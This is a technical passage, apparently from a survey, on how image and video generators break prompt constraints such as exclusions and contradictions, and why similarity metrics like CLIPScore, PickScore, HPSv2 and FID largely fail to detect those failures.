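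GPT-Image-1.5 can therefore follow a plain exclusion of a whole object in most cases. It still fails on 28% of users' own exclusions, so plain wording does not always help, particularly when the exclusion concerns an attribute. The user also has to know which word will cause trouble. A prompt can mention several things that do not belong in the picture, and the user may discover the problem only after seeing the result.

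### Contradictory requests

A generator could also avoid a silent failure by indicating that it can't satisfy the prompt. *LogicVal* tests this with contradictory prompts. One asks for five objects, each of which must be rubber or metal, but also includes the line "No object is either rubber or metal". Each prompt also tells the model to return an empty scene if the description is contradictory.

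Gemini-3-Pro-Image returned an empty scene for 23% of these prompts. GPT-Image-2 did so for at most 1%, and the retrained open-weight models for at most 2%. In nearly all other cases, the models drew a scene that had to break at least one constraint. The open-weight models' low rate may be partly due to their extra training, which used only pictures that contained objects.

*LogicVal* reports these results for 129 contradictory prompts, but its inventory lists only 104: 25 with one constraint, 10 with three and 69 with six. Gemini's exact rate, 23.25%, matches 30 out of 129. The two totals may differ because 129 counts images, not prompts. The researchers wrote every prompt in a short and a long version, which would make 208 contradictory requests, and Gemini returned no image for 185 of its 1,018 requests overall. If many of those 185 requests were contradictory, the 23% would understate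 how often Gemini gave the user some sign of a problem.

The annotators judged only the images, so the test would also miss any text warning from a chat assistant built on the same model.

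## Why a similarity score barely reacts to a broken constraint

Most of the failure rates in the previous section come from people, VLM judges or programs that checked each output for something specific. CLIPScore is easier to run and works for any prompt, because it doesn't need a list of requirements. For the same reason, it can give a beach without snow nearly the same score as a beach with snow.

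### From two vectors to one score

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the score to judge image captions. Earlier measures compared a new caption with captions people had written for the same picture, while CLIPScore compares the caption with the picture itself. It was originally used to score different captions for one picture, but researchers who evaluate generators use it to score different pictures for one prompt.

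In the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used, the image network shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and produces a single vector of 512 numbers, $v$. The text network converts the text into another vector of 512 numbers, $c$. The score is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

The maximum turns negative cosines into 0, although Hessel and colleagues never observed one. Their cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the cosine by 100 instead, so a cosine of 0.3 becomes 30 rather than 0.75. Neither factor changes which of two pictures scores higher, so any insensitivity to a broken constraint must come from the cosine.

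### Why the default scores nearly as well as the request

Let $c$ be the text vector of the request, "a snowy beach with waves", and $c^\circ$ the vector of its default prompt, "a tropical beach with waves". The two prompts differ in one word, so their vectors lie close together. All vectors here have length 1, which means that a cosine is simply a dot product. For any picture $v$,

$$|\cos(c, v) - \cos(c^\circ, v)| = |v \cdot (c - c^\circ)| \le \lVert c - c^\circ \rVert$$

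A picture's scores with the two prompts therefore differ by at most the distance between the prompts, $\lVert c - c^\circ \rVert$. Suppose a picture of a tropical beach matches the default prompt as well as a picture of a snowy beach matches the request. When both pictures are scored against the request, the tropical one can score at most that distance below the snowy one.

This limit is fairly loose. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) measured the distance between pairs of captions that swap the colors of two objects, such as "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". In the CLIP version that Hessel and colleagues used, the average distance was 0.237, which is more than half the usual range of cosines. The difference in scores reaches the limit only if the picture's vector points exactly along the line between the two text vectors, so the difference should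 be much smaller in practice.

A simplified encoder shows the difference in size. Suppose that each vector records how much of each thing a text or picture contains, and is then rescaled to length 1. The numbers below are invented for illustration. "Everything else" stands for content the prompt doesn't mention, such as clouds, rocks and the style of the photograph.

| | Beach | Waves | Snow | Sand | Everything else | Cosine with prompt | CLIPScore |
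|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: a snowy beach with waves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Snowy beach, plain picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.397 | 0.99 |
| Snowy beach, busy picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0.240 | 0.60 |
| Sandy beach, plain picture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.265 | 0.66 |
| Sandy beach, busy picture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.160 | 0.40 |

Replacing the snow with sand lowers the cosine of the plain picture by 0.132, while adding unmentioned content to a correct picture lowers the cosine by 0.157. The plain sandy beach, which breaks the prompt, therefore scores higher than the busy snowy beach, which satisfies it.

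Unlike the product of the feature scores $s_1, \ldots, s_K$ from the first section, which a single 0 turns into 0, the cosine in the simplified encoder depends on their average:

$$\cos(c, v) = a \cdot \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_K}{K}$$

Here $a$ is the cosine of a picture that meets every requirement and has the same amount of other content. With $K$ requirements, one violation removes $1/K$ of that score, so the penalty shrinks as the number of requirements grows. With three requirements, the plain picture loses a third of its score. With ten, it would lose a tenth, or about 0.04, and normal variation between pictures could easily hide a drop that small.

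Lo derives the same relationship more formally for an encoder that adds up one vector for each object with its attribute. If a text and a picture otherwise match perfectly, replacing one of $k$ parts lowers the cosine by about $1/k$. Adding a part, such as an unwanted car on an otherwise correct street, lowers it even less. In Lo's simulation, adding a ninth object to a scene with eight lowered the cosine by 0.057, compared with about 0.125 for replacing one.

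Real encoders do more than add, because the vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence, but their scores still behave much like averages. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, gave CLIP queries of the form "A and B" and compared the scores of photographs that contained both objects, one or neither. The score followed the average of the two objects' matches (a correlation of 0.82) more closely than the weaker match (0.74), which it would follow if CLIP treated "and" as a strict requirement. Photographs with both objects had the highest average score for only 60% of the object pairs. For the rest, photographs with just one of the objects scored higher.

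CLIP can still detect a wrong object when nothing else changes. Hessel and colleagues gave it pairs of captions for the same photograph, one correct and one with a noun replaced, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. Using the same photograph for both captions removed the variation between pictures that causes the problem in the table above. Comparing the scores of two generators brings that variation back, because they produce different pictures.

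For videos, averaging the cosine over frames also ignores their order. A clip of a wave flattening a sandcastle gets the same score when played in reverse. An event late in the clip affects only some of the frames, so if it is visible in a quarter of them, the average rises by only a quarter of the gain in those frames.

### What contrastive training leaves out

CLIP's training is contrastive, so the networks learn to pick out each picture's own caption from a large batch. The other captions usually describe unrelated things, such as a kitchen or a bridge, so the networks can match a photograph of a horse eating grass by finding the caption that mentions a horse and grass. Word order hardly matters unless the batch also contains a caption such as "the grass is eating the horse".

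Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that this kind of matching depends little on sentence structure. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard collections and tested how well several models, including CLIP, could still match pictures and captions. Most models did only slightly worse. This suggests that a "bag of words", meaning the words of a text without their order, is nearly enough for this task.

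A similarity score can't reliably show which attribute belongs to which object, a link researchers call binding. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested CLIP on choosing between captions such as "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky", it was right 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) confirms this result for comparisons between images and text, but shows that the problem doesn't occur when images are compared with images or text with text. CLIP's image and text encoders may therefore each capture binding information that the cosine similarity between their outputs doesn't use.

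Lo puts a number on how little training rewards binding. Let $r$ be the chance that an incorrect caption in training names the same objects and attributes as the correct one. Compare a scoring rule that handles binding with a version of it that ignores which attribute goes with which object. The first rule's advantage in training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is at most

$$r \ln 2 + \text{a small remainder}$$

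The remainder is negligible if captions with different content are easy to tell apart. For example, if one incorrect caption in a million had the same content, handling binding would improve the loss by less than a millionth. The proof covers a simplified loss that compares one correct caption with one incorrect caption at a time, while CLIP compares thousands at once. Still, it explains why more data of the same kind may not help, since the improvement depends on the proportion of incorrect captions with the same content, not the total number of captions.

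The same reasoning probably applies to counts and exclusions. Few batches contain one caption with three dogs and another with four in the same scene, and few captions mention what a picture lacks. But Lo's theorem concerns only binding, and the paper's measurements do not cover counting or relations.

Lu and colleagues identify two further limits in CLIP's design. The first is the softmax, a function that converts a picture's scores with all the captions in a batch into shares that add up to 1. One caption's share can rise only if others fall, so training makes captions compete even when several are true of the same picture. The second is that the standard score uses a single vector for each picture. CLIP also computes vectors for patches of the picture, but the score discards them and so loses much of the information about small details and their location.

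The first limit cannot explain most of the problem. SigLIP, a later model from Google, removes the competition by replacing the softmax with a loss computed separately for each pair of picture and text. It still did no better than CLIP on tests of binding and negation.

### Negation moves the score in the wrong direction

For a missing element such as snow, the cosine usually falls, though not by much. For an exclusion, it can rise when the picture breaks the prompt. In the simplified encoder, "a highway at sunset with no vehicles" has components for the highway, the sunset and the vehicles, and the word "no" adds nothing. Leaving aside unmentioned content, a picture of a highway at sunset with cars then has a cosine of 1. The correct picture lacks one of the three components, and its cosine is only

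$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.82$$

Alshehri and colleagues found the same reversal in CLIP. For each object, they ranked photographs by their similarity to a query such as "a dog", and again by their similarity to "no dog". The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.94. For queries such as "a dog", a photograph that contained the object scored higher than one that didn't in 88% of comparisons. For queries such as "no dog", the photograph without the object should have scored higher, but it did so in only 11.2% of comparisons. Chance would be 50%, so CLIP does much worse than chance on exclusions.

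The word "no" does change the text vector. Alshehri and colleagues split each query's vector into the vectors for the objects themselves and a remainder contributed by the other words. For queries such as "no dog", the remainder alone ranked photographs correctly 68% of the time, so it pointed in roughly the right direction, but it was too weak to outweigh the part for the dog. Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy from 12% to about 66%. Amplification did not help with "neither A nor B", because there the remainder itself favored photographs that contained the objects, and it was right only 17% of the time when used alone.

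Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested the reverse task with their benchmark NegBench, in which a model chooses the correct caption for a picture from four options. Some captions state what the picture includes, and others state what it lacks. The best of the five CLIP models in their main comparison was right 39% of the time, with 25% expected by chance. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption was a plain statement, but only 3% of the time when it was a negation. Models often chose captions that denied something clearly visible. The word "dog" in "This image does not include a dog" is apparently enough to match that caption to a photograph of a dog. Larger models did no better, even with seven times as many parameters.

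In their video study, Kang and Zwicker found that CLIP detected missing elements but not broken exclusions. They generated clips from default prompts and used CLIP to compare each clip with its default prompt and with the original request. For rare compositions, the clips were closer to the default prompt, so CLIP did register the change from "snowy" to "tropical". For exclusions, the two similarities did not differ. A clip made from "a highway at sunset" matched that prompt and "a highway at sunset with no vehicles" equally well.

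This check is small, and some of the highways were empty by chance. Together with the results on photographs, though, it suggests that a low CLIPScore is weak evidence that a requested element is missing, and that a high CLIPScore is no evidence that an excluded object is absent. If two pictures differ only in whether the excluded object is present, the one that contains it will usually score higher.

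### Whether the limit is one of principle

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that these failures are unavoidable for any score that compares two vectors by their cosine, rather than flaws in particular encoders. They list conditions that an ideal encoder would have to meet and argue that an encoder that represents basic content correctly cannot also represent binding, spatial relations or negation correctly. (This is Raphi Kang, not Taewon Kang of the video studies.)

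Their argument about binding starts from a picture with two objects. Its vector should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from all others, and they calculate that the best position is the normalized sum of the two. They then treat an attribute as a small shift of an object's vector toward the text for that attribute. With these two assumptions, a red car and a black ball give

$$\text{car} + \text{red} + \text{ball} + \text{black}$$

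apart from some weights. A black car and a red ball give the same sum in a different order, so the two pictures have identical vectors, and no score can distinguish them.

The weak point is the word "best", because their first condition requires only that a picture be closer to the objects it contains than to those it doesn't. The exact sum is just one of many positions that meet this condition. Lo states a version of the conditions in full and proves that an encoder can satisfy all of them, including the ones for binding, if no scene contains more objects than half the number of dimensions (up to 256 objects for vectors of 512 numbers). The proof chooses a separate position for each scene within the region that meets the first condition, instead of building the position from the scene's parts. Proofs that binding is impossible therefore need an extra assumption, such as that vectors add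 up word by word.

Lo's proof guarantees that the correct caption scores highest, but the margin may be tiny. The proof also assigns positions freely to a finite list of scenes, whereas a trained network has to handle scenes that weren't in its training data. Lo also shows that, in one common type of encoder, the margin shrinks by a constant factor each time a phrase is nested inside another. The version of that proof for vectors of limited length is still missing a step.

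Lo's paper does not cover negation, so the argument of Kang and colleagues on that point needs a separate answer. They conclude that the vector for "not $x$" must be the exact opposite of the vector for $x$. But they also require that two negated texts, such as "not a cat" and "not a dog", be more similar to each other than "a cat" and "a dog" are. Reversing both vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged:

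$$(-x) \cdot (-y) = x \cdot y$$

The two requirements are therefore incompatible. But the second concerns the similarity between two texts, which a score for generated pictures never measures. If only the ranking of pictures matters, the opposite of the "dog" vector works for "no dog", because a picture with a dog would have a lower cosine with it than a picture without one. No encoder can serve every purpose at once, but the contradiction doesn't rule out a useful score for exclusions.

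Retraining gives a more practical test, and it has helped on several benchmarks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further with difficult captions, made by swapping words in the correct ones. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on attributes, up from 62% for CLIP, and 81% on relations such as "the dog is behind the tree", up from 63%. Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP on millions of captions with negations, which raised its accuracy on their multiple-choice test from 39.2% to 54.4%.

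Their retrieval results show why such gains need a control. When CLIP searched for photographs using descriptions with negations, the right photograph was among the top five in 48.0% of searches before training on negated captions and 57.8% after. Training instead on the original captions of the same pictures, without the added negations, raised the share to 54.5%. About two thirds of the improvement thus came from the additional training, not the negations.

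Alshehri and colleagues also tested five retrained encoders on queries such as "no dog". The encoders scored the photograph without the object higher in only 9.3% to 19.0% of comparisons, compared with 11.2% for the original CLIP. NegationCLIP, the encoder that barely improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 on negated prompts, did best. Alhamoud and colleagues had trained two of the five, and both had improved on the multiple-choice test.

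The two results are compatible because the tests hold different things fixed. The multiple-choice test compares several captions for one picture, so training can improve the result by lowering some captions' scores for every picture. But if the score for "no dog" drops equally for all pictures, their order doesn't change, and a photograph with a dog still ranks above one without. Scoring a generator requires ranking pictures correctly for a fixed prompt, so good multiple-choice results are not enough to recommend an encoder for that purpose.

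Encoders could place two captions with swapped colors further apart than they do now. Lo calculated the maximum distance between such captions if each stayed as close as it is now to a neutral list of the same words. Across 18 encoders, the actual distance was 25% to 35% of that maximum. NegCLIP had the highest percentage, but the difficult captions used to train it may not be the reason, because it also differed from the other models in its training data and in how much of the network was retrained.

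Changing how text and pictures are compared may be more effective than changing the encoder. Kang and colleagues left CLIP's networks unchanged but compared every word of the text with every patch of the picture, then trained a small network to score the resulting grid. Accuracy on one test of spatial relations rose from 30.5% to 63.7%, with 25% expected by chance. Accuracy on the COCO photographs in Alhamoud and colleagues' multiple-choice negation test rose only from 41.5% to 48.6%. Much of the information about location therefore seems to disappear when CLIP reduces a picture to one vector, but negation is difficult even with the full grid.

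An easier workaround for simple exclusions is to use CLIP to estimate the probability that a photograph contains the object, then subtract that probability from 1. When Alshehri and colleagues did this, the photograph without the object scored higher in 88.7% of comparisons. CLIP could already detect the object, and the error arose only when a single cosine had to reflect both the object and the word "no".

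The limit can thus be overcome in principle, at least for binding and for ranking pictures on a simple exclusion, but no encoder in these tests did so while still using ordinary cosine similarity.

### Realism and consistency scores

Many evaluations also report scores that make no use of the prompt. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A neural network trained to classify photographs turns every picture into a vector. FID then compares the means $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$, which describe the spread, of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) vectors:

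$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower value means the generated set resembles the real one more closely. The Kernel Inception Distance also compares the two sets but measures distance differently. Lu and colleagues point out that such scores are single numbers, so they cannot show which attributes went wrong.

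The FID formula has no term for the prompts. If someone shuffled the generated pictures among the prompts, so that the prompt for a snowy beach was paired with a picture of a kitchen, FID would stay the same.

FID can even give a better score to a generator that ignores the constraint than to one that follows it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that FID used a single feature, equal to 1 for a picture with snow and 0 otherwise, and that 2% of the real beach photographs contain snow. The generator receives only requests for snowy beaches. If it always draws snow, the FID is $(0.02 - 1)^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.98$, where 0.14 is the standard deviation of the feature in the real photographs. If it never draws snow, the FID is $0.02^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.02$, which is much better because a lower FID means a closer match. Using real photographs chosen to match the prompts would correct this bias,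 but such photographs are hard to find for snowy beaches and other rare compositions.

Video quality scores can also miss a broken constraint. VBench, a widely used benchmark for video generators, measures qualities such as smooth motion, sharp images and the consistency of the subject and background separately from whether a clip matches the prompt. It measures subject consistency by comparing image features between frames. If a prompt asks for a wave to wash a sandcastle flat, a clip in which the sandcastle stands untouched should score very well on that measure, while a clip that follows the prompt should score lower because the sandcastle's appearance changes.

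## What happens when similarity metrics are tested against human verdicts

Testing a similarity metric directly requires images that people have already judged correct or incorrect. Researchers often report the result as ROC-AUC, another name for the AUROC used earlier for demand. Here it is the probability that a correct image scores higher than an incorrect one, and guessing would give 0.5.

*LogicVal* tested CLIPScore against human verdicts on prompts with one logical constraint, using 710 images from each of four models. CLIPScore's AUC was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the model. Images that satisfied the prompt and images that violated it had the same average cosine similarity, 0.22.

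This result is more certain for some models than for others. GPT-Image-2 satisfied the prompt in about 410 of its images, so chance could move its AUC by only about 0.04 in either direction. The retrained Qwen-Image satisfied it in about 12, so chance could move its AUC by about 0.16. For Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the score correlated with the human verdict at 0.158, which is probably a real effect but accounts for only 2.5% of the variation. For GPT-Image-2, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.081.

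The test was also hard for CLIPScore. Every prompt began with the same long description of the allowed scene, followed by the constraint. The researchers had to use Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, and the constraint was a small part of the text it encoded. The AUC also compares images from different prompts. If some prompts produce higher cosines than others regardless of the image, that variation could hide a small but consistent drop within each prompt.

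### Two images from the same prompt

Huang and colleagues avoided the second problem by comparing images in pairs. Their five open-weight models made two images for each prompt from different seeds. They took the pairs in which one image was an over-realization and the other was correct, then checked which image scored higher.

Besides CLIPScore, the tests covered PickScore and HPSv2, two preference scores from networks trained to predict which of several generated images people would choose. Both networks start from a version of CLIP, so they may share some of its weaknesses. The table gives the share of pairs in which the wrong image scored higher. A metric with no information about the failure would be wrong on 50% of pairs, and a good one on close to 0%.

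| Pairs | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Exclusions | 75% | 72% | 65% |
| Mental states | 56% | 67% | 72% |
| Figures of speech | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Hidden objects | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| Wrong image is disruptive | 69% | 72% | 69% |
| Wrong image is silent | 44% | 44% | 50% |

The figures for all pairs have margins of 10 or 11 percentage points, so all three scores favored the wrong image more often than chance would explain. The other rows are less certain because they include fewer pairs. The row for exclusions matters most, since every wrong image in it breaks a stated constraint. It also agrees with the geometry described in the previous section, where naming an object raises the score of any picture that contains it.

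Hidden objects are an exception. CLIPScore and HPSv2 were higher for the correct image in 62% of those pairs, though there may be too few pairs for this to mean much. For silent over-realizations, as Huang and colleagues define them, the three scores were close to chance, so they did not consistently penalize or reward the stray object.

An automatic annotator, Claude Opus 5, labeled these images, so the comparison depends on how well its labels match human ones. Huang and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for over-realizations was 0.70 between the annotator and people, and 0.75 between two people. For exclusions it was 1.00, so the labels behind that row are the most reliable.

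Averages over all images can conceal what the pairs reveal. On exclusion prompts, images with the forbidden object and images without it had the same average PickScore (22.9) and the same average HPSv2 (0.30). Yet within pairs, both scores were usually higher for the image with the object. CLIPScore did differ on average, in the wrong direction: 0.72 with the object and 0.66 without it. (These values are evidently on the scale that multiplies the cosine by 2.5.)

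For prompts about mental states, CLIPScore seems to depend mainly on whether the imagined thing is visible, and hardly at all on whether it appears in a form the prompt allows. Correct images averaged 0.74 if they showed the thing in an allowed form, such as a thought bubble, and 0.67 if they left it out. Images that wrongly showed it as a real part of the scene averaged 0.73.

### Which constraints the scores register

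Similarity metrics match human verdicts better on plain positive requests. Elfatairy and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 600 images from their negation benchmark. The annotators answered one yes-or-no question about each object and each statement in the prompt, and an image's human score was the share of requirements it met.

The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare the images' ranking by human score with their ranking by each automatic score. Tau is roughly the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

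They tested six scores. CLIPScore, BLIPScore and the score from NegationCLIP are cosines from different encoders. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are preference scores. Over all 600 images, tau ranged from 0.124 for BLIPScore to 0.277 for PickScore. When the researchers compared each annotator with the majority of the other two, tau was 0.711. Five of the scores compare as follows on particular kinds of prompt:

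| Score | All images | One positive statement | One negated statement | Color prompts | Material prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.131 | 0.385 | −0.013 | 0.459 | −0.040 |
| NegationCLIP | 0.166 | 0.294 | 0.029 | 0.461 | −0.018 |
| ImageReward | 0.186 | 0.205 | −0.111 | 0.381 | −0.086 |
| HPSv2 | 0.223 | 0.383 | 0.207 | 0.442 | 0.253 |
| PickScore | 0.277 | 0.491 | −0.019 | 0.566 | 0.112 |

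CLIPScore and PickScore agreed moderately with people on single positive statements, such as "a red cup", but not on single negated statements, such as "a non-red cup". Each value comes from only 90 images and has a margin of about 0.16, but chance is unlikely to explain the drops for CLIPScore and PickScore. It could explain the smaller drop for HPSv2. BLIPScore had the lowest value on negated statements, −0.222, so it tended to rank the images in the opposite order from people.

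NegationCLIP did little better than CLIPScore on negated statements, which matches the earlier finding that retrained encoders still rank photographs badly for queries such as "no dog".

Agreement with people also varied by type of constraint. On color, all six scores agreed at least somewhat with people, from 0.200 for BLIPScore to 0.566 for PickScore. On material, four of the six were slightly below zero. On the four kinds of relation, such as "above" and "near", none exceeded 0.35. People also found relations harder to judge than colors, but they still agreed with each other far more closely than any of the scores agreed with them.

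Agreement returned on the longest prompts, which have two positive and two negated statements, with tau between 0.222 and 0.428 for all six scores. This is probably because these prompts name more objects. Images often leave some of them out, and each missing object lowers both the human rating and the cosine. The scores may therefore reflect missing objects without detecting whether the image follows the negations.

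The scores also appear better or worse depending on the statistic. On pairwise ranking accuracy, which treats ties differently from tau, CLIPScore reached 73.5% and PickScore 82.9%, compared with 95.0% for a human annotator. By this measure, the scores contain useful information about the images as a whole, though less than a person's judgment does.

### A familiar picture with a wrong detail

When a generator relaxes a constraint, the wrong picture is usually also the more familiar one. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) introduces ProtoBias, a benchmark built around this combination. One of its prompts requests an animal by a pond, with exactly one small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and meets the branch condition, while the wrong image shows a cat and breaks it. Both are animals, so only the branch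 should decide which image scores higher.

Language models wrote two detailed descriptions for each prompt, one with the less typical animal and one with the more typical animal and a changed detail. The detail was a count, a color, a position relative to something else, or a place in the foreground or background. Three image generators then made images from both descriptions. Two VLMs checked every image against its own description, without seeing the prompt or the other image, and both had to approve it.

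The resulting 45,400 pairs cover animals, objects and people. An object pair might match a bean bag with a chair. In the pairs about people, the familiar image follows a social stereotype, such as one that links a nationality with wealth, and the correct image goes against it. Two automatic measures of visual quality showed almost no difference between the correct and the wrong images, so better rendering is unlikely to explain the results.

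Six people compared 900 of these pairs and could also answer that neither image was better. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct image won:

| Judge or score | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human annotators | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| BLIPv2Score | 33% | 39% | 43% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
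| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |

CLIPScore was right on 25% of the pairs, while a coin toss would be right on half. It would also have been right on about half if it had ignored the branch and treated all animals alike, so it was systematically scoring the cat and its counterparts higher. VLM-based judges also fell well short of people on these pairs.

These numbers reflect two effects. The score is insensitive to the detail that makes the image wrong, and a typical animal matches the word "animal" more closely than an atypical one does. Comparing two pictures of a cat, one with the right branch and one without, would isolate the first effect. Comparing correct pictures of a cat and a cockroach would isolate the second.

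The prompts also leave the unusual element unnamed, whereas a request such as "a snowy beach with waves" names the snow. A named element gives CLIP something to match in the correct picture, so the error rates in ProtoBias may be higher than they would be for rare compositions. They apply more directly to prompts that combine a small constraint with a broad word that has a familiar default.

### Training a score on the failure

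Roy and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by training Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM, on about 12,000 ProtoBias examples to score the correct image higher than the wrong one. The resulting evaluator, ProtoScore, chose the correct image in 95% of the test pairs about animals, 91% of those about people and 98% of those about objects. Before this training, the model chose correctly in 27%, 38% and 32% of pairs when simply asked to rate each image.

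These rates are higher than those of the human majority, yet kappa between ProtoScore and people was only 0.18 to 0.23. The two results are easier to reconcile with some arithmetic. On animals, ProtoScore chose the correct image 95% of the time and people 91% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree on about

$$0.95 \times 0.91 + 0.05 \times 0.09 \approx 0.87$$

of the pairs. A kappa of 0.182 then corresponds to actual agreement of about 89%, if one ignores the pairs for which people had no preference. ProtoScore and people usually made the same choice. The low kappa means that when people did not pick the intended image, ProtoScore usually picked it anyway.

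ProtoScore may have detected details that people missed. It may also have learned how the benchmark constructs its pairs. In every training pair, the correct image is the one with the less typical subject, so a model could do well by favoring unusual animals and ignoring the branch. A metric that did this would be unreliable on ordinary prompts.

Results on other tests weaken the most extreme version of this concern. Each item in Winoground has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a metric passes only if it matches them all correctly. ProtoScore passed 64.2% of the items, compared with 7.8% for CLIPScore and 6.8% for PickScore. However, the comparison doesn't include Qwen3-VL-4B before its training on ProtoBias, so much of ProtoScore's advantage may come from the original model. On TIFA160, a set of pictures with human ratings, ProtoScore agreed with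 the ratings on 68.4% of pairs and CLIPScore on 54.1%.

### Single pictures and averages

A score that is nearly useless for one picture can still be informative when averaged over many. Suppose that satisfying images score higher than violating ones by $\delta$ on average, and that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The AUC is then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

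where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With invented values of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.03$, the AUC is about 0.59, so a single comparison would be wrong about 41% of the time.

Suppose a new version of the generator reduces the violation rate from 50% to 20%. The average score should rise by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. With 400 images from each version, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.002, so a rise of that size could be due to chance. With 4,000 images from each, the standard error falls to about 0.0007 and the improvement becomes clear.

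This works only if nothing else about the pictures changes, since plainer backgrounds alone can raise the cosine similarity. A rise in average CLIPScore is therefore weak evidence that violations have become rarer, even for constraints whose violation lowers the score.

For exclusions, averaging makes matters worse, because it removes the noise and leaves an error in direction. Huang and colleagues report the average scores of all eight generators on their templated exclusions, which makes it possible to compare the scores with the failure rates:

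| Model | Broken exclusions | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 0.67 | 23.3 | 0.31 |
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 0.61 | 22.7 | 0.29 |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 0.64 | 22.9 | 0.28 |
| SD3.5-Medium | 34% | 0.69 | 22.5 | 0.28 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 0.66 | 22.9 | 0.30 |
| OmniGen2 | 51% | 0.70 | 22.9 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 0.73 | 23.2 | 0.31 |
| SD3.5-Large | 64% | 0.71 | 22.9 | 0.30 |

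Models with higher CLIPScores broke more exclusions, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Qwen-Image had the highest CLIPScore and tied for the highest failure rate. PickScore correctly ranked GPT-Image-1.5 first, but it ranked Qwen-Image second. The two models tied on HPSv2.

Eight models are a small sample, and they differ in more than their handling of exclusions. Ideogram, for instance, also had the lowest CLIPScore on prompts about mental states and figures of speech, perhaps because of its style or its prompt rewriting. But the pattern holds among the five open-weight models alone, which received the prompts unchanged. For hidden objects, the same calculation gives a correlation near zero.

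Whether similarity metrics can detect a broken constraint therefore depends on the constraint and the number of pictures. None of the tests supports using such a score to accept or reject a single picture. Over many pictures, the scores contain some information about missing objects and wrong colors. Kang and Zwicker found the same for missing elements in video, in a small check with default prompts. The scores contained almost no information about the logical rules in *LogicVal*, and for exclusions, CLIPScore tended to be higher when the picture broke the constraint. These tests do not cover exact clock times, uneven splits or events late in a clip.

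### When the score does the choosing

Roy and colleagues say developers also commonly use these scores to choose a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training, and to filter large sets of generated pictures. They warn that a metric's errors could shape the resulting models, but they do not measure this effect.

Many users generate several images and keep the one with the best score. The matched pairs of Huang and colleagues are the closest thing to a test of this practice. If exactly one of two images is correct, choosing at random keeps the wrong one half the time. Choosing by CLIPScore would have kept the wrong one in 64% of all pairs and in 75% of the exclusion pairs.

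For constraints like those in *LogicVal*, choosing the image with the highest CLIPScore should make little difference to accuracy. GPT-Image-2 satisfied 58% of the single-constraint prompts. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the highest-scoring image out of ten would also be correct about 58% of the time. Selection should help where the score does indicate correctness, as with color.

The same reasoning applies to filtering training data. In a data set made entirely of exclusion pairs like these, half the pictures would contain the forbidden object. Keeping only the picture with the higher CLIPScore from each pair would raise that share to 75%. Captions such as "no horse" would then appear beside pictures of horses more often, and a model trained on the filtered set would probably learn to ignore the word "no".

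The effect on a real data set would probably be much smaller, because captions, like user prompts, rarely contain exclusions. But a model could learn what an exclusion means mainly from those few captions, so errors in them may have a disproportionately large effect.

Some training methods use a score as a reward, adjusting the generator so that its pictures score higher. When a prompt excludes an object, CLIPScore would reward the generator for drawing it, since pictures that contain the object score higher on average. PickScore and HPSv2 would do so less consistently. These are predictions based on the scores of finished pictures. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Roy and colleagues trained a generator on these rewards. A direct test would be to train one model with such a reward and another without it, then count how often each draws an excluded object.

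## Scores that check each requirement

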